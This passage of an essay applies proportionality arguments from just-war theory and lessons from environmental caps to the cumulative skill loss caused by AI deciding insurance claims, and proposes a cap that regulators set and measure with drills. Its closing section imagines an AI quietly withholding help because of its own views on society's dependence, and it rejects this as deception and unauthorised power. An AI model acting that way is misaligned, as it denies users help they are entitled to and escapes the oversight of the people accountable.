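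| Rise in dependence | Saving | Chance that this step crosses the threshold | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 25 percent | €100 million | 3.1% | €58 million |
| 25 to 30 percent | €100 million | 7.1% | €134 million |
| 30 to 35 percent | €100 million | 12.7% | €241 million |

Someone who looks only forward would take the first step and refuse the second. They don't need to count past help against anyone, because the dependence it left is part of the present situation. I think this makes the Prospective View the right one for dependence. If retraining brings the country back from 25 to 20 percent, the Prospective View also sensibly allows it to add the five points again at the old risk, whereas the Quota View would count them as already used.

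Rodin also argues that before starting a war, a government should count the losses from a possible defeat as well as those from fighting, because avoiding defeat will later become a reason to keep fighting. Similarly, the claims office should include in the cost of adopting AI the 420,000 euros it would lose in the first three months of a withdrawal, multiplied by the probability of a withdrawal.

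Rodin also imagines a squatter who accidentally starts a fire in someone else's house. The squatter had no right to be there, but now has to stay and put out the fire. Similarly, a provider that should never have made its customers so dependent may still owe them continued service while they relearn. But the revenue it would lose doesn't justify keeping them dependent, just as an important letter due at the house doesn't justify the squatter's staying. Rodin's *The War Trap* (2015) extends the argument to projects that are unjust as a whole but justified from now on.

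### What developers tell their models about reliance

A developer who trains a model to decide claims whenever someone asks is effectively making that choice for millions of cases, because copies of one model respond in much the same way, while a clerk who hands a claim to the model makes it for only one. The developer can also estimate in advance how much dependence the model's willingness to decide claims will add, which no clerk could do. This makes the developer's policy a natural thing to judge.

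Anthropic has published a long description of how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls this description the final authority and says that any other training or instruction should be consistent with it. A change to one paragraph can therefore affect a very large number of conversations.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) notes that copies of a model share the same parameters, so their choices are correlated and a consistent mistake compounds. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and consider which way of responding would be best overall.

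Their test for reliance concerns the individual user. They want Claude to avoid fostering reliance that isn't in the person's interest, and they accept reliance the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if the person has said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

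This is a good test of whether AI is serving one person, but it can't detect a harmful total level of reliance. Every clerk in the country might decide on reflection that they don't need to know how to value roofs. Each might be right if enough others keep the skill. If they all give it up, the training courses close and nobody can take over in an outage, an outcome none of them endorsed. Asking which response would be best across everyone who might send the message comes closer to addressing this, as long as "best" includes effects that build up between users and over time.

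On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of the values, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update adds defaults to support human agency.

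It is uncertain how much this changes in practice. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Reliance produces many difficult cases, such as a trainee who wants to learn the job but also needs a correct answer by noon.

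### Four rules and one case

Suppose three AI providers in our country expect to receive 150 million claims over the next few years, 50 million each. For each claim, the AI can decide it, refuse to help or guide the clerk. Guidance means that the clerk decides first and the AI points out possible mistakes. It saves 1.20 euros a claim instead of 2, but adds only a fifth as much dependence. The possible results, with money in millions of euros, are:

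| What the AI does | Added dependence | Saving | Expected cost of crossing | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides all 150 million claims | 15 points | 300 | 433 | −133 |
| Decides 60 million and refuses the rest | 6 points | 120 | 78 | +42 |
| Guides the clerk on all 150 million | 3 points | 180 | 28 | +152 |
| Refuses all of them | 0 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One possible rule is to ignore any increment too small to notice. Under this rule the AI decides every claim, because each adds only a ten-millionth of a point, and the country can expect to lose 133 million euros overall. The rule takes little effort to apply and does no damage when the total will stay far from any threshold, but it allows the same increments when the total will come close to one or cross it.

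Another rule counts each act's expected share of the harm as part of its cost. This share depends on the level the total is expected to reach, as the last section explained. At the present level of dependence, the share is 0.67 euros a claim, so deciding a claim looks worthwhile. If the AI is going to decide all 150 million claims, the share is 5.93 euros, and deciding a claim looks harmful.

This rule is unstable when copies of one model apply it and can only help with a claim or refuse. If every copy expects the others to help, each calculates a charge of 5.93 euros and refuses. The total then stays low, so the charge should have been 0.67 euros and they should all have helped. People with different expectations might end up somewhere in between, but identical copies will tend to make the same mistake. The outcome is stable only if the copies help with about 57 million claims and refuse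 the rest, which someone has to coordinate.

A developer can avoid this by judging its policy as a whole. A single provider with all 150 million claims would see that deciding them all is a bad policy and that guidance is the best one. But with three providers, each might consider only its own 50 million claims. Deciding those would save 100 million euros and add five points of dependence, at an expected cost of 58 million if the others added none. Each policy would seem worthwhile on its own, but together the three would lose 133 million.

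The remaining rule is to cap the total and divide the headroom among those who want to use it. At a tolerated risk of about 5 percent, the country has six points of headroom. The three providers could use all of it to decide 60 million claims, or use only half of it to guide clerks on all 150 million. A cap prevents the worst result, but it allows either of these uses and so doesn't ensure the best one.

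Just-war theory has a separate condition, necessity, for choosing between acceptable options. Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains that a war can be proportionate and still fail this condition because less destructive means would achieve the same benefits. Guidance doesn't achieve quite the same benefits as a full decision, so necessity in this strict sense wouldn't require it. But Hurka treats necessity as a comparison of net effects, and on that basis guidance is clearly the better option.

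I would use the cap as the outer limit and compare policies to decide how to stay within it. I would count an individual act against the cap only if it is unusually large, such as handing over a whole procedure, so most acts would need no calculation.

### Lessons from rivers and carbon

Environmental regulators have long had to deal with small harms that add up. US rules from 1978, which the White House withdrew in 2025, required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever was responsible for them. These assessments often failed to limit the total harm. An agency could compare a road or mine with all the damage in a region and conclude that the project's share was insignificant. It could also treat an already damaged landscape as the baseline. The underlying law also required agencies only to study the effects,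 not to avoid them.

In the United States, regulators set a total for a polluted river by estimating how much of a pollutant it can take each day and still meet its quality standard. They then divide that amount among factories and sewage plants, diffuse sources such as farms, and a margin of safety. Factories and sewage plants need federal permits, but most farm runoff does not, so a river can stay over its limit even when every permit holder complies. A cap on AI dependence would have a similar enforcement gap if it covered large providers but not models that companies download and run themselves.

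Carbon budgets show how much the limit depends on the risk people accept. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 degrees, but only 300 billion for an 83 percent chance. The difference was about five years of emissions. Governments never agreed on how to divide the budget. Each country makes its own pledge under the Paris Agreement, and the emissions these pledges allow add up to more than the budget.

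Even an agreed cap can be too loose. When the European Union began trading emission permits in 2005, governments relied partly on companies' own forecasts of their emissions and gave them more permits than they needed. By 2007 the price had fallen almost to zero. A regulator that based a cap on providers' forecasts of AI use could also set it too high.

A budget for AI dependence should differ from a carbon budget in one respect. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that the total emitted is what matters, while practice can reduce dependence. A lasting limit is therefore more like the daily load of a river. In the claims office's running total, each AI-decided case added $k = 1/45$ of a case to the monthly loss, and practice removed a fraction $\rho = 0.1$ of the loss each quarter. To keep the loss at or below a maximum $D_{\max}$ of 1,500 cases a month, the office can let AI decide at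 most

$$n = \frac{\rho\,D_{\max}}{k} = 0.1 \times 1{,}500 \times 45 = 6{,}750$$

cases a quarter, down from 9,000. If practice days doubled $\rho$, the limit would rise to 13,500 and the office wouldn't have to cut its delegation at all.

### A working procedure

A regulator could set and apply a limit in six steps, illustrated here with the same country.

1. Measure the lasting withdrawal loss with drills. Here it is 20 percent.
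2. Estimate the threshold, and how likely it is that there is one. Here the estimate is 42 percent.
3. Subtract a safety margin, and publish the reasons for it. With a margin of 16 points, the cap is 26 percent.
4. Rank the ways of helping by how much benefit they give for each point of dependence. Deciding claims saves 20 million euros a point and guidance saves 60 million, so guidance should be the default. Keeping a training course open or a second provider under contract can reduce the harm of a withdrawal even if AI use stays the same.
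5. Compare each new drill with the forecast. If guidance has added two points when the forecast was one, revise the ranking before extending it to other work.
6. Decide in advance which results will change the policy, and how long each change takes to work.

Dependence in this country is growing by 3 percentage points a year. If a change in the AI's defaults takes three months to have an effect, dependence will rise by another 0.75 points in that time, so the change has to begin at about 25 percent. New training courses take much longer to have an effect, so they have to begin now. A single alarm at 26 percent would be too late for both measures.

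Rodin's demand for stronger evidence is useful when someone wants to raise the cap. Suppose dependence reaches 25 percent, and a provider then publishes a study that puts the threshold at 50 percent. The study may be right, but people would then have a strong motive to believe it. The regulator could commit beforehand to raising the cap only after a second team has repeated the result, but lowering it after one good study. It should give the same scrutiny to claims that compulsory practice has created more headroom, since the evidence for such practice so far comes from simulations.

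### Who bears the limit and who sets it

A limit on the total can wrong a person who needs help now. If a flood has destroyed someone's home and no clerk is free, the country's having reached its limit is a poor reason to refuse them. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe" and that failing to help usually has a downside. The limit should therefore mostly affect how the AI helps. In our example, the AI could decide a quarter of the claims and guide clerks on the rest without exceeding six points. The regulator could reserve part of that quarter for urgent cases.

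The same quarter leaves room for choice, which partly answers the charge of paternalism. Guidance can be a default that users override when they just want the answer. Askell and colleagues warn against imposing a notion of what is good for people, and a limit that protected clerks only from their own considered choices would impose one. McMahan holds that wholly voluntary self-sacrifice generally can't be disproportionate, though the same loss may be if a government orders it. A freelancer who knowingly lets a skill fade is in a different position from a clerk whose employer requires AI. But the freelancer's choice can still affect other people if it helps close the course where they would have learned the skill.

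If the regulator gives headroom to whoever asks first, late users can reasonably object. Offices that adopted AI early would take most of it, and a small office that could finally afford AI would find none left. Because practice restores headroom, the regulator can ask early adopters to make room by retraining their staff. It could also divide the allowance by need and reserve a share for newcomers. Either arrangement will be contentious, and the failure to divide the carbon budget suggests that governments should settle the allocation before headroom becomes scarce.

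Competition limits what one provider can achieve. If one of the three switches to guidance and keeps its customers, the country adds 11 points of dependence instead of 15. If half of its customers leave for the other two, the country adds 13. The provider has still done some good, but less than it would estimate from its own logs. It also bears the whole commercial cost, so a cap that covers every provider would be fairer and more effective.

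An AI system shouldn't set the limit itself, even if it can do the arithmetic. It sees one conversation at a time, and a mistaken estimate would affect every copy. If it quietly gave people less help because of its own views about society's dependence, it would be deceiving them and using power nobody gave it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to prioritize human oversight during the current period of AI development. According to KIberblick, OpenAI's new Spec similarly tells models to stay correctable and to make errors and risks visible. A model can follow a default that people set openly, tell users when it is giving guidance instead of an answer, and report signs that users are losing skills. The people who have access to the drills and must answer for the result can then decide whether to change the default.
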